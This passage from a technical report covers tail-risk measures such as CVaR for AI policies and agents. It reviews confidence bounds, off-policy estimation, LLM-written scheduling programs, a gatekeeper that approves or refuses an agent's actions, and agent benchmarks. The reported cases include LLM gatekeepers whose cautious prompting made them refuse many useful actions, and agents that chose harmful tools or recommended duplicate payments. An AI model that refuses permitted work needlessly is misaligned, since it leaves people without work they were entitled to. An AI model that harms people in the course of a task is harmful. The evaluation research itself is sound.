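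DKW's main advantage is that it covers the whole distribution. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, point out that limits on several measures hold at the same time, so an evaluator can report the share and CVaR without widening either interval. They built the method into a program that simulates probabilistic models. In a coupon-collecting model, the average of the lowest 30% of results was 8.90 after 100 runs, with an interval from 4.56 to 10.14. After 1,000 runs it was 8.71, with an interval from 7.28 to 9.21, about a third as wide.

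The DKW margin covers the whole distribution but is equally wide everywhere, even though the number of cases in a thin tail varies less from sample to sample than the number in the lower half. An earlier bound by Brown (2007) accounts for this difference. When α falls from 5% to 1%, Brown's limit on how severe the tail can be widens by a factor of 2.2, while the limit based on the fixed DKW margin widens by a factor of 5.

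The calculation that gave −47 uses the method in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019). Their limit on how mild the tail can be is always tighter than Brown's when there are more than three cases, and their limit on how severe it can be was tighter in most but not all of their tests. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) replaces the range of possible losses in the margin of error with the CVaR itself, so a policy with mild bad cases gets a narrower interval.

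Policy B's record also allows a much better lower limit. By the 3/*n* rule, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of effects are worse than −4, the worst one observed. Setting 0.3 percentage points of the 5% tail to −60 and the other 4.7 to −4 gives a lower limit of −7.4. But if even one of the 1,000 queries had reached the time limit, this method would give −60, and the DKW limit would be better.

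These limits all assume that the test matches real use. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) extends the reasoning to samples from a substitute, such as a simulator, whose distribution differs from the real one by at most a known amount. If that amount is 2 percentage points, the evaluator must still assume the worst possible value for 2 of the 5 percentage points in the tail, however many times they run the simulator.

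### Noise in the measured effects

Noisy measurements make the tail look worse than it is. Suppose every action has a true effect of +1 and the evaluator measures each one with a standard error of 2. About 31% of the measurements are negative, and their CVaR at α = 10% is about −2.5, although the policy never does harm. Adding more cases doesn't correct this, but measuring each case 16 times and averaging would reduce the standard error to 0.5 and the share of negative measurements to about 2%, and would raise CVaR to about +0.1.

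This is a bias only if the noise comes from the measurement. If the action itself sometimes saves a second and sometimes wastes one, the negative results are real and should count towards the share of realised effects that are negative.

A common remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves each noisy estimate towards the average. It gives better estimates of individual effects but makes their spread too narrow. Suppose the true effects are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the measurement error is again 2:

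| Effects used | Standard deviation | Share negative | CVaR at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 1.5 | 25% | −1.6 |
| Raw measurements | 2.5 | 34% | −3.4 |
| Shrunken estimates | 0.9 | 13% | −0.6 |

Measuring every case twice gives limits on either side of the true CVaR. The evaluator uses the first measurements to select the worst 10% of cases and averages their second measurements. On average, the result is less negative than the true CVaR, because noise in the first measurements brings in some cases that don't belong in the tail and leaves out some that do. In this example the result would be about −0.6 and the CVaR of the raw measurements is −3.4, so the true value lies between −3.4 and about −0.6.

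### Estimating a new policy from an old policy's log

Running a new policy can be expensive or unethical, but the operator may already have a log of an older policy's decisions. *Off-policy evaluation* uses that log to estimate how the new policy would perform. Huang and colleagues developed a version called off-policy risk assessment, which estimates the whole distribution of results under the new policy, then calculates any measure from it.

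This is a distribution of results, and the operator can convert it to a distribution of effects only by knowing the baseline result for each case. Suppose a database records how long each query took before anyone changed an index, so every logged result can be expressed as seconds saved. The old policy chose a bold index with probability 20% and a cautious one with probability 80%. The new policy would reverse these probabilities.

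Each logged decision gets an *importance weight*, which is the probability that the new policy would have taken the logged action divided by the probability that the old policy took it. Here the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for bold indexes and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for cautious ones. To estimate the share of results at or below any value *t*, the evaluator adds up the weights of the logged results at or below *t* and divides by the number of decisions. With 100 logged decisions, this might give:

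| Effect | Index | Logged decisions | Weight of each | Estimated share under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Bold | 2 | 4 | 8% |
| +1 | Cautious | 80 | 0.25 | 20% |
| +5 | Bold | 18 | 4 | 72% |

The mean effect would double from 1.5 to 3.0, but the share of negative-effect actions would rise from 2% to 8%, and CVaR at α = 5% would fall from −3.4 to −10. An operator who estimated only the mean would see the improvement but miss the worse downside.

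The estimate of 8% rests on two bad decisions. It would have been 4% if the log had contained one, and 12% if it had contained three. The weights also don't always add up to 100%. They would total about 119% if the old policy had happened to choose 25 bold indexes. The evaluator can cap the distribution at 100%, which leaves the low end unchanged, or divide every weight by the total. Either correction introduces some bias, which disappears as the log grows.

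Huang and colleagues proved that the largest error anywhere in the capped distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The guarantee is loose. In the index example with 10,000 logged decisions, it limits the error to about 11 percentage points with 95% confidence, while the standard error of the 8% estimate is about 0.6 points. The resulting error in CVaR can be as large as the error in the distribution multiplied by the range of results and divided by α. With a range of 15 and α = 5%, each percentage point of error in the distribution can change CVaR by up to 3.

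The *doubly robust* version adds a model that predicts the distribution of results for each case and action. It starts from the model's prediction for the new policy, then corrects it with the weighted differences between what happened and what the model predicted. Suppose the model gives bold indexes a 5% chance of an effect of −10, half the rate in the log. Its prediction for the new policy is 0.8 × 5% = 4%. The correction is

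(4/100) × (2 × 0.95 − 18 × 0.05) = 4%,

which brings the estimate back to 8%.

A good model also reduces the effect of luck. Suppose the old policy happened to choose 30 bold indexes, of which 3 had an effect of −10. Weighting alone would give 12%. With a model that correctly predicts a 10% failure rate, the correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate stays at 8%. The estimate is called doubly robust because, when the old policy's probabilities are unknown, it converges on the right answer if either the model or the estimated probabilities do.

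Huang and colleagues tested both versions on logs they built from classification datasets. On one dataset, the doubly robust version needed about a tenth as much data as weighting alone to reach the same error. On another, weighting alone did better until the sample grew, because the model was poor when data were scarce. The model without corrections gave relatively large errors in the risk measures, even though its error over the whole distribution was competitive. The plotted CVaR is the average of the worst half of results, which is much easier to estimate than the average of the worst 5%.

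All of these estimates except the model's own need *overlap*, meaning that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one would take. If the old policy never chose an index, the log has no information about that index's failures. If it chose the index once in a thousand cases, each of those decisions could have a weight of up to 1,000. A simple check is whether the weights average close to 1. An average near 0.9 in a large log suggests that the new policy would take unlogged actions in about a tenth of cases. The average doesn't show whether staff chose actions for reasons they never recorded, which would also bias the estimate.

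Weighting is much less precise on long tasks because the weights of successive steps multiply. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first with probability 80%. Over 20 steps, the average squared weight is about 470, so 10,000 logged episodes give roughly as much information as 21 episodes of the new policy. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* that in the worst case no estimator can improve on the error rate of weighting by more than a constant factor. They also developed a doubly robust version, which can reduce the variance considerably if the model is good.

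### Luck in the training data

Averaging the CVaRs of separately trained versions of a policy leaves out part of the risk from unlucky training data. Besbes and Rieger call the missing part the *sample-risk premium*.

The premium can be positive even if every version is as good as possible. In the simplest case, a safe action always has an effect of −1, while a risky one has an effect of 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 with probability 1/4. At α = 50%, the safe action has a CVaR of −1. The worst half of the risky action's outcomes is split evenly between −2 and 0, so its CVaR is also −1.

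Now suppose an algorithm looks at one past result of the risky action and chooses the safe action if that result was −2. It chooses the safe action a quarter of the time. Over many trainings, 3/16 of the effects are −2, 4/16 are −1 and 9/16 are 0. The CVaR of the pooled effects is

(3 × −2 + 4 × −1 + 1 × 0)/8 = −1.25.

Both actions are optimal, so each trained version would score as well as the ideal policy if tested separately. The pooled tail is worse because the −2s from versions that chose the risky action displace milder results from the other versions.

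More training data reduces the total loss but can increase the premium's share of it, so a large share can accompany a small loss. Besbes and Rieger give the example of a seller who pays half the selling price for each unit and learns from past demand how many to order. With 110 past observations, the learned policy's CVaR at α = 10% falls short of the ideal by 0.0098, and the premium accounts for 76% of this. With 6,430 observations, the shortfall is 0.0014, and the premium accounts for 97%.

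A hospital that installs one version and never retrains it faces only that version's tail, while a vendor that trains a separate version for each of 500 hospitals faces the pooled tail. Monthly retraining on a growing archive probably falls in between, because successive versions share most of their data, whereas Besbes and Rieger assume a fresh sample each time.

### Spending the test budget on the tail

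An evaluator who can start a test from any intermediate situation doesn't have to wait for failures. For example, the evaluator can reconstruct the prompt that a language model would receive after giving a wrong answer, then sample what the model does next. Bourigault and colleagues use this approach in a method called Tail-Influence Sampling.

The method begins with a pilot that samples every situation equally often. It uses the results to build a rough model of the task and estimate how much the random outcomes in each situation affect the final CVaR. It then divides the remaining tests among the situations in proportion to that influence, except for a small share that it divides equally. It calculates CVaR from these new samples only.

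In a simulated walk beside a cliff, this reduced the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate by 76% compared with spending the same budget on complete runs, and by 41% compared with testing situations in proportion to how often the policy reaches them.

The method did badly when the pilot used more samples than its information justified. In a test where all ten situations mattered equally, its error was 4.3 to 5.4 times that of equal sampling. It also failed when the pilot missed rare outcomes. A pilot with 20 samples of a situation has an 82% chance of missing a failure that occurs 1% of the time, and the method may then give that situation too few tests. In a task where language models repeatedly reviewed their own answers, allocating tests by how often each situation was visited beat the basic method for all six models at the largest budget and six model calls per run. Equal sampling also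 beat the basic method for two of the models.

Bourigault and colleagues therefore averaged the tail-based allocation with one based on visits. In the same setting, the combined version had the lowest error for five of the six models. But in reviews of financial calculations, a similar combination that used influence on the mean instead of the tail did clearly better in 15 of 16 settings. Failures in those reviews were often rarer than α, in which case CVaR depends only on the mean. All of these tests drew responses from fixed, previously recorded distributions, so they don't show how well the method would work on a model that changes during testing.

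Han and colleagues' planner simulates each plan at five fixed levels of luck, from very good to very bad, rather than sampling at random. Each simulation keeps the same level at every step. In a task with a risk of overload, the planner had an overload rate of 0.5%, compared with 2.5% when planning for average conditions, but its average result was worse. The method can help rank plans, but it measures the tail poorly because real bad luck rarely lasts for the whole task. For a battery system, it put the tail cost at about 303, while simulations with independent luck at each step gave about 9.

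### Keeping CVaR near a target during use

A CVaR measured before release may no longer apply once users or conditions change. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that continuously adjusts a system to keep its CVaR close to a target. In one test, a filter blocks any language model response whose predicted toxicity is above a threshold. Toxicity is a loss between 0 and 1, so a higher CVaR is worse here.

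The method keeps a running estimate *c* of the cut-off that separates the worst 15% of responses from the rest. After each response, it calculates

*c* + max(toxicity − *c*, 0)/0.15

and compares the result with the target of 0.1. If the result is higher, the filter becomes stricter by 0.05 times the difference, and if it is lower, the filter becomes looser in the same way. Then the method updates *c* using all the responses so far.

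Suppose *c* is 0.05. A response with a toxicity of 0.5 gives 3.05, and the threshold falls by about 0.15. A harmless response gives 0.05, and the threshold rises by 0.0025. With *c* fixed, it would take 59 harmless responses to undo the drop from the toxic one.

Chen and colleagues proved that the CVaR of all losses up to round *T* exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √*T*, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The proof requires that the losses have known limits and that sufficiently strict settings reduce them to their minimum. The filter can always reach that minimum by showing no response, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the system remains useful. The constant is also so large that, with the settings of the toxicity test, the formulas guarantee only that the CVaR is at most about 0.26 after 10,000 rounds, compared with the target of 0.1.

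In practice the method kept CVaR much closer to its target. Chen and colleagues tested it on responses from a small Llama model, making toxic responses more frequent over time, and CVaR stayed near the target of 0.1. A fixed threshold, set on the first 1,000 samples, blocked far more responses than necessary and so kept CVaR well below the target. They also used the method to split a portfolio between American shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. CVaR stayed close to its target on average but rose modestly in crises such as 2008, because the method reduces risk only after losses have occurred.

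The method also requires observing the loss after every round. An automatic toxicity score is available immediately, but the harm from a bad medical recommendation may take months to appear.

### Tails rarer than the data

With 1,000 cases, the worst 0.1% is a single case, and anyone who wants to know about rarer events has to assume a shape for the tail. Suppose the worst 5% of effects begin at −10 and average −15. In an exponential tail, the probability falls by the same factor for every extra unit of loss. In a power-law tail, it falls by the same factor every time the loss doubles, here by a factor of 8. Both shapes fit these two numbers exactly, but they give very different forecasts:

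| Tail level α | CVaR with an exponential tail | CVaR with a power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −15 | −15 |
| 0.1% | −35 | −55 |
| 0.001% | −58 | −256 |

The 50 cases in the observed tail may be too few to tell the two shapes apart, and the shapes differ more as the events become rarer.

The same problem affects confidence limits when losses have no upper bound. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives limits for losses whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal or an exponential distribution. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) also covers heavier tails by truncating the losses and assuming a known bound on the average of some power of their size. No sample can confirm that assumption, because a loss could be large enough to violate it but too rare to appear in the sample.

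Extrapolation also assumes that rare losses have the same causes as common ones. The running times of slow queries may support a forecast of even slower queries, but not of how often an AI agent will delete the database. Estimating that risk requires tests in which the agent could delete it.

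## Controlled tests that score AI systems on the mean, the share and the tail

In a controlled test, whether a replay or a simulation, the evaluator can observe both outcomes. However, the test cases may not resemble those the system will handle in use, and the score may leave out something that matters. Researchers have run such tests on scheduling programs, gatekeepers that approve an AI agent's actions, and rules that assign medical treatments.

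### Scheduling programs written by a language model

Karimi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write programs that accept or reject requests for a graphics processor. The model had a budget of $30 per run and revised its program after receiving a score computed on two days of recorded Azure requests. The researchers varied what this score rewarded, did five runs with each version of the score, and tested the resulting programs on five later days. The table gives averages over the five runs. Effects are percentages of the average value per stream under first come, first served.

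| What the search rewarded | Mean effect | Share of streams made worse | CVaR at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | +29.8% | 7.5% | −9.2% |
| Mean effect, with hard streams added | +39.0% | 10.4% | −12.2% |
| Mean result, with altered request values (RAISE) | +35.5% | 7.4% | −8.6% |
| 5th percentile of effects | +12.3% | 0.2% | +4.1% |
| 1st percentile of effects | +8.7% | under 0.01% | +4.6% |
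| CVaR of effects at α = 5% | +12.3% | under 0.01% | +6.0% |
| None (a rule designed by people) | +6.2% | 0% | +2.4% |

Adding hard streams to the search, a common remedy for rare failures, raised the mean here but also raised the share of negative-effect actions and the size of the worst losses. The search still maximised an average, so larger gains on some streams could outweigh heavy losses on others. RAISE, an existing method that makes streams harder by changing the value of the requests, raised the mean and left the downside roughly unchanged. It keeps each stream's length fixed, and most of the losses came from short streams.

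A small example shows why stream length matters. Suppose a processor has one free slot and receives a request worth 1. On 90% of streams, a request worth 3 arrives later. Waiting gains 2 on those streams and loses 1 on the others, so the mean effect is +1.7, the share is 10% and CVaR at α = 5% is −1. A search that rewards the mean will favor programs that wait. The mean-based program that Karimi and colleagues print does this by forecasting how many requests are still to come and keeping room for them. The CVaR-based program counts its rejections and after a while stops turning away low-value requests, so even a fairly short stream can fill the processor. The human-designed rule in the last row limits rejections in a similar way.

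Some of the differences in the table may be luck. The mean effect of +29.8% has a standard deviation of 17.3 points across the five runs. Karimi and colleagues also rewarded the program's raw mean result, which should be equivalent because the baseline's average is fixed, and got +25.7%. A gap of four points can therefore arise from the search alone. The tail results differed much more between rewarding the mean (−9.2%, standard deviation 6.0) and rewarding CVaR (+6.0%, standard deviation 0.3). The advantage of CVaR over the 5th percentile is less certain on this task, but it also appeared on the two other tasks that the researchers examined closely.

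Whether the safer program is better depends on how much the operator cares about the tail. If the operator puts a weight of *w* on CVaR and 1 − *w* on the mean, the CVaR-based programs beat the first row only when *w* is above about 54%, and the second row only when it is above about 59%.

### Why a good tail implies a good mean

The worst 5% of effects can't have a higher average than all the effects, so if CVaR is positive, the mean is too. Karimi and colleagues measure added cost, so in their notation a negative CVaR guarantees a lower average cost. The reverse does not hold, as the first row of the table shows.

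This guarantees an improvement in the mean but not a large one. On two other tasks, the CVaR-based programs also had the better mean. When packing virtual machines onto servers, they improved on the baseline by 8.5% on average, against about 7.5% for the mean-based programs. When choosing server locations to shorten the distance to clients, they improved on it by 7.8%, against 4.7%. Although the mean-based search rewarded the mean directly, it must have missed better programs or fitted its training cases too closely.

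### What a certificate depends on

After each search, Karimi and colleagues froze the program and, on most tasks, ran it and the baseline on about 28,000 new workloads. They certified the program if the lower 99% confidence limit on its CVaR was above zero. Of 35 programs, five for each of seven tasks, 24 passed. All five passed on each of three tasks: processor requests, virtual machines, and packing a list of items known in advance. Four passed on routing network traffic, three on server locations, two on matching pairs that arrive one at a time, and none on packing items that arrive one at a time.

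With this many workloads, the limit assigns the worst possible effect to about 0.9 of the 5 percentage points in the tail. The researchers worked out that effect from the program's code and the limits on the workloads, and it could decide the result. On server locations, all five programs had a positive CVaR in the test. Three computed the baseline's solution as well as their own and returned the better one, so they could never do harm. The other two made no such comparison, so the researchers had to allow for an added distance of 134,000, and neither passed.

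Returning the better of two solutions reduces the share of negative-effect actions to zero, but it requires running both methods. It works only when the whole problem is available before the program makes a decision. The processor task is a harder test of caution because the program can't reverse a rejected request when the stream ends early. For that task, the researchers calculated the largest possible loss by checking every state the program could reach. The certificates guaranteed tail gains of 2.8% to 4.2%, compared with a measured gain of 6.0%.

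In the task that produced no certificates, where items arrived one at a time, the CVaR-based programs did worse than the baseline on only 0.08% of workloads. But two of the five programs had reverted to the baseline, so their CVaR was zero. In another search, the researchers rewarded programs for minimizing the worst-case gap to the optimum on small problems, where they could compute the optimum. Programs from that search did worse than the baseline on 11% of the larger workloads.

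A certificate, where one exists, can greatly understate the improvement in the gap to the optimum. On small server-location problems, the CVaR of the effect guaranteed that the average of the worst gaps would shrink by between 6 and 28 units. It shrank by between 1,685 and 2,157 units, from 2,173. The programs gained most where the baseline was furthest from the optimum and least where it was already good, and the cases with the smallest gains determine the CVaR of the effect.

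### A gatekeeper for an agent's actions

Many AI agents act through software tools, and an operator may want a second program to approve each action first. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) tested such programs on 1,890 simulated cases. The actions included adding a database index, restarting a service and changing how long a system keeps its logs. Each type of action helps in about half of its cases and does harm in the rest, so its name is almost no use in predicting its effect.

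The gatekeeper has to judge the action from a log of past decisions, and it can misjudge the action if a hidden factor affected both the decisions and their outcomes. Statisticians call this *confounding*. Suppose engineers mostly restart a service when traffic, the hidden factor here, is about to fall. Response times then improve after restarts even if restarting slows the service down. The hidden factor is weak or absent in 1,050 of the cases. In the other 840, Rovai made it strong enough to reverse the apparent effect, so that harmful actions look useful and vice versa.

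CIVeX, the gatekeeper that Rovai proposes, starts from a diagram of the factors that influence the action and the outcome, including any hidden factor. If the diagram implies that the effect can be estimated from the log, CIVeX estimates it and approves the action when the lower 95% confidence limit is at least zero. If not, CIVeX requests an experiment when the action is cheap and reversible, and otherwise refuses the action. For each request, the simulation supplies data in which the action was assigned at random.

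The table shows results for the 840 cases with a strong hidden factor. Both percentages are shares of all cases, including those in which the gatekeeper refused.

| Gatekeeper | Harmful actions approved | Useful actions approved | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows every effect | 0% | 54.5% | +2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 39.4% | +2.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning first | 1.0% | 28.0% | +1.82 |
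| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning first | 0% | 20.0% | +1.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-word answer | 10.2% | 39.4% | +1.57 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0% | +0.99 |
| Approve everything | 45.5% | 54.5% | −0.03 |
| Follow the raw association in the log | 28.3% | 6.9% | −0.27 |

The language models received the same diagram and a summary of the log. Asking Opus to reason step by step, with two worked examples, removed its harmful approvals but halved its useful ones. Sonnet had the higher average utility and Opus had the lower share of harmful actions, so the choice between them depends on which measure the operator considers more important. Both rows cover five of the seven batches of cases because the budget for model calls ran out.

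Part of the models' caution came from their instructions. Rovai warned them in the prompt that harmful approvals carried a heavy penalty and told them to abstain when in doubt. However, the scoring rule subtracted only the size of the harm plus a small amount for a harmful approval. A prompt that stated the actual penalty might have produced more approvals and a higher utility. Both models are also older than Opus 5, which Karimi and colleagues used.

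### How the scoring rule and the hidden factor shape the result

Refusing every action earns +0.99 because of how Rovai defines utility. Approving a useful action adds the size of its effect, and approving a harmful one subtracts it. Refusing a useful action subtracts 30% of the size of its effect. Refusing a harmful action adds the full size of its effect, even though nothing happens.

If the baseline is to do nothing, every refusal has an effect of zero, and the test can be rescored from the published averages. Ignoring the small cost of acting, the oracle scores the available gain plus the avoidable harm, and approving everything scores the gain minus the harm. The gain must therefore be about 1.37 per case and the harm about 1.40. CIVeX's score of +2.23 then corresponds to a mean effect of about +0.96, which is 70% of the oracle's +1.37 rather than the 81% that Rovai reports. CIVeX still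 scores well above refusing everything, which scores zero, but its CVaR at α = 5% is also zero because it refuses far more than 5% of cases.

Rovai varied the penalties for missing an opportunity and for acting, and CIVeX beat a policy of refusing every action in all 20 combinations. Rovai did not vary the credit for refusing a harmful action.

CIVeX's advantage in these 840 cases also depends entirely on the experiments. When Rovai replaced every request for an experiment with a refusal, utility fell to +0.99, the same as refusing everything. A real experiment takes time, and some of the actions tested will do harm. In the other 1,050 cases, CIVeX scored +2.04 without experiments, compared with +1.43 for refusing everything, so analyzing the log was enough to improve utility.

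Which gatekeeper performs better depends on the strength of the hidden factor. In the 1,050 milder cases, following the raw association was perfect, approving no harmful actions and scoring +2.90, against +2.29 for CIVeX. When Rovai raised the strength in steps, the share of harmful approvals under the raw association rose from 0.2% at a strength of 1.5 to 5.1% at 2.0 and 30.5% at 2.5, the setting used for the 840 cases.

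Suppose one case in ten is misleading, like the 840, and the rest resemble the 1,050. Following the raw association then gives a mean of +2.58, against +2.28 for CIVeX, but it approves harmful actions in about 2.8% of cases and CIVeX approves none. CIVeX has the better mean only if more than about a fifth of cases are misleading. Rovai chose that fraction for the simulation, so the results can't show what it is in a real company.

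CIVeX also assumes that the diagram is correct. Rovai tested errors in the diagram by marking known factors as hidden, and CIVeX still approved no harmful actions. But this kind of error makes CIVeX more cautious. The dangerous error is leaving out a hidden factor that exists, because CIVeX would then rely on a misleading log.

Rovai also applied CIVeX to recommendation data from the online fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, where the task was to approve only items with above-average click rates. A naive rule approved 8 good items and 8 bad ones out of 48, and judged 27 items correctly in total. It must therefore have refused 19 bad items, which means 27 of the 48 were bad. CIVeX approved no bad items and also judged 27 correctly. The 27 bad items account for all of its correct judgments, so it must have refused the 21 good items too. Its share of harmful approvals was zero because it approved nothing.

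### When optimising the tail gives a worse tail

*Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (Fang, Chen and Liu, 2026) reports simulations in which training a system on CVaR made the tail worse. Each simulated randomised trial had 1,000 patients, two treatments and ten recorded characteristics. Each method learned a rule for choosing a treatment, and the researchers scored the rule on 10,000 new patients. CVaR here refers to the patients' outcomes, not to the effects of treatment.

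| Random variation in outcomes | Rule | Mean | CVaR at α = 10% | Patients given the wrong treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Best possible | 1.810 | −0.699 | 0% |
| Normal | Trained on the mean | 1.805 | −0.712 | 3.4% |
| Normal | Trained on CVaR | 1.776 | −0.768 | 9.2% |
| Heavy upper tail | Best possible | 9.244 | +0.615 | 0% |
| Heavy upper tail | Trained on the mean | 8.670 | −0.339 | 43.2% |
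| Heavy upper tail | Trained on CVaR | 9.074 | +0.279 | 19.0% |

In both settings, random variation is the same under either treatment, so changing a patient's treatment moves the whole range of possible outcomes up or down without changing its shape. The treatment with the better mean therefore also has the better worst cases. The same rule is best by every measure, and the methods differ only in how well they find it from data on 1,000 patients.

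With normal variation, the mean-based method benefits from using every outcome and from correctly assuming a linear relationship. A method trained on CVaR at α = 10% learns mostly from the worst tenth of outcomes. The results fit this explanation. Moving the training target further from the tail, from α = 25% to α = 50%, improved the CVaR at 10% from −0.754 to −0.742.

When outcomes have a heavy upper tail, a few patients do extremely well by chance. They distort the averages so much that the mean-based rule gives 43% of patients the wrong treatment. Training on CVaR puts little weight on these patients and produces a better rule, even when rules are scored on the mean outcome.

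Fang and colleagues also compared the mean and CVaR using the same estimates for both, which avoids the other differences that can exist between two training methods. They used a forest of decision trees to estimate the full distribution of outcomes for each patient and treatment, then chose treatments by each measure. With normal variation, choosing by the mean was wrong for 7.5% of patients and choosing by CVaR for 8.5%. With a heavy upper tail, choosing by the mean was wrong for 37% and choosing by CVaR for 12%.

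These simulations therefore contain no true conflict between the mean and the tail. *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* describes a case with such a conflict. Treatment raises the average outcome by 1.5 at every value of a recorded characteristic *v*, which runs from −2 to 2. But an unrecorded coin flip decides whether 2.2 + 0.9*v* is added to or subtracted from each person's outcome under treatment. At *v* = 2, treatment on average raises the outcome by 5.5 for half of the people and lowers it by 2.5 for the rest.

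A rule based on average effects treats everyone, which by the simulation's formulas leaves about 34% of people worse off. The formulas also imply that the best rule for CVaR at α = 10% treats only people with *v* below about −0.36, or 41% of the population. More data can't make the two rules agree, because the mean and CVaR have different best rules here.

An evaluator who finds poor tail outcomes can use this difference to choose a remedy. If the treatments or actions only shift outcomes up or down, a better estimate of the mean effect will improve the tail too. If an action widens the spread of outcomes, the training target has to include some measure of the tail.

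The distinction is rarely so clear in real data. Fang and colleagues applied their forest to an HIV trial with 1,046 participants on two drug combinations. The outcome was the change in the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. Choosing treatments by the mean gave an average gain of 54.0 and a CVaR at α = 25% of −108.8. Choosing by CVaR gave 45.0 and −105.4, so the average was nine cells lower and the tail about three cells better. A third rule, which counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains and overweights small probabilities, did better than the CVaR rule on both measures, with 53.6 and −104.6. Each figure varied by 12 to 22 cells across random splits of the data, so the ranking of the rules is only suggestive.

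### From the test to a deployed system

Replaying recorded requests gives the most direct evidence because the cases are real and the evaluator sees both outcomes, but the evidence covers only what the evaluator records. Karimi and colleagues rejected programs that ran too slowly on the training workloads, but most of the generated programs exceeded the time limit on new server-location problems, including some with excellent results in the tail. An operator who needs answers within five milliseconds could deploy a certified program whose answers arrive too late to use.

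A certificate also applies to one program and one set of workloads, so it no longer holds if customers start sending shorter streams. If the workloads stay the same and the second version passes against the first and the third against the second, then the third also improves on the first, because CVaR is subadditive. A company that updates a system every month could therefore compare each version only with the one before it.

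Neither test gives strong evidence about the next system built by the same method. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, none of 150 searches for scheduling programs produced a certificate. For CIVeX, if the 1,890 cases were independent, zero harmful approvals would put the true rate below about 0.16% with 95% confidence. But the cases came in seven batches, and Rovai notes that if only the batches count as independent, the upper limit is 43% of batches.

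Simulations can include rare harms that nobody would risk in practice, but whoever builds the simulation decides how often they occur. The HIV trial used real patients, but it can't show which of them either rule would make worse off. An operator can check whether earlier results still apply by running a small live trial that randomly assigns some cases to the baseline. This would measure the mean effect under current conditions and show whether the range of outcomes has changed since the test.

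## How to report the downside beside average performance

Developers of AI agents often report success rates and average returns without the details a reader would need to work out how often an agent makes things worse, or by how much.

### What published evaluations report now

CVaR comes from finance, so studies that test AI trading agents are a natural place to look for tail measures. Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 such studies in *Agentic Trading*. Fifty explain how they separated the test period from earlier data, 47 state their trading costs, 47 give rules for carrying out orders, and 48 describe how they chose the assets, including whether they dealt with companies that later disappeared. A CVaR from a test that ignores trading costs is no more reliable than the average from the same test. Xia and colleagues ask researchers to name the risk measure they try to limit, such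 as volatility, CVaR or maximum drawdown, but did not count how many studies report one.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, applied stricter criteria to 18 studies and found that none fully documents its trading costs or the timing of its information. Of the ten studies with real market prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year. A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 5% of days in any of those eight studies' tests is at most about a dozen days.

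*Maximum drawdown* is the largest fall in a running total from a peak to a later low. Unlike CVaR, it depends on the order of results. Policy A's drawdown would be 100 if its five losses of 20 came in a row, but 20 if they were evenly spaced among its gains. Its CVaR at α = 5% is −20 in both cases. Drawdown is useful to an operator who could run out of money partway through, but each record has only one maximum drawdown, so a single record gives little idea of how much the figure might vary.

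Some trading tests report much more than others. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, reports returns alongside maximum drawdown, the decisions risk checks blocked and the orders the simulated market rejected. The main baseline is buying and holding the same assets. By contrast, the public contest Alpha Arena gave six models $10,000 each to trade with and publishes their profits and losses without detailed operating records, according to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026).

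Outside finance, evaluations usually report a pass rate as their main result. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 100 everyday computer tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for correctness and safety. Each model tried each task three times at every setting. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average, passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one of the three attempts 75.1% of the time and all three 48.8% of the time.

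If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of passing, all three attempts at a task would pass 24% of the time and at least one would pass 95% of the time. In the actual results, failures cluster on particular tasks: all three attempts passed on 48.8% of tasks, all three failed on about 25%, and results were mixed on about 26%. Someone who can check the work and try again benefits from the 75.1% of tasks where at least one attempt passed, while someone who relies on the agent for the same job every day needs the 48.8% figure. Many evaluations can't separate these two rates. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports results on five agent benchmarks, but it uses three attempts per task on only one of them and a single attempt on the other four.

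ShellBench also counts safety failures, which occurred in 15.7% of all runs and 9.4% of GPT-6 Astra's. But Koc and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no safety grade does not measure harm. In one task, 40% of answers recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In another, 79.5% failed because they had no adequate plan for collecting a child from school, and an answer that never mentioned the child also counted as a failure of this kind. The grader is a language model and makes mistakes. Human reviewers agreed with 81 of the 84 safety passes they checked, but only 10 of the 17 safety failures.

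The main score in Scale AI's *PropensityBench* (2025) is also a frequency, the share of scenarios in which a model chooses a harmful tool. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluations of agents that offer help unasked report both how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Its proposed measures include the rate of unauthorised actions, harm weighted by severity, near misses and how often someone could undo the damage.

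### A report format for policies A and B

The following format covers both the frequency and the severity of losses. The table below uses it for policies A and B. The added assumptions are that the effects are seconds saved per database query, that 80 of the 100 queries read data and 20 write it, that A's 15 zeros are write queries it did not change, and that two of B's ten losses are on write queries.

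| Line of the report | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
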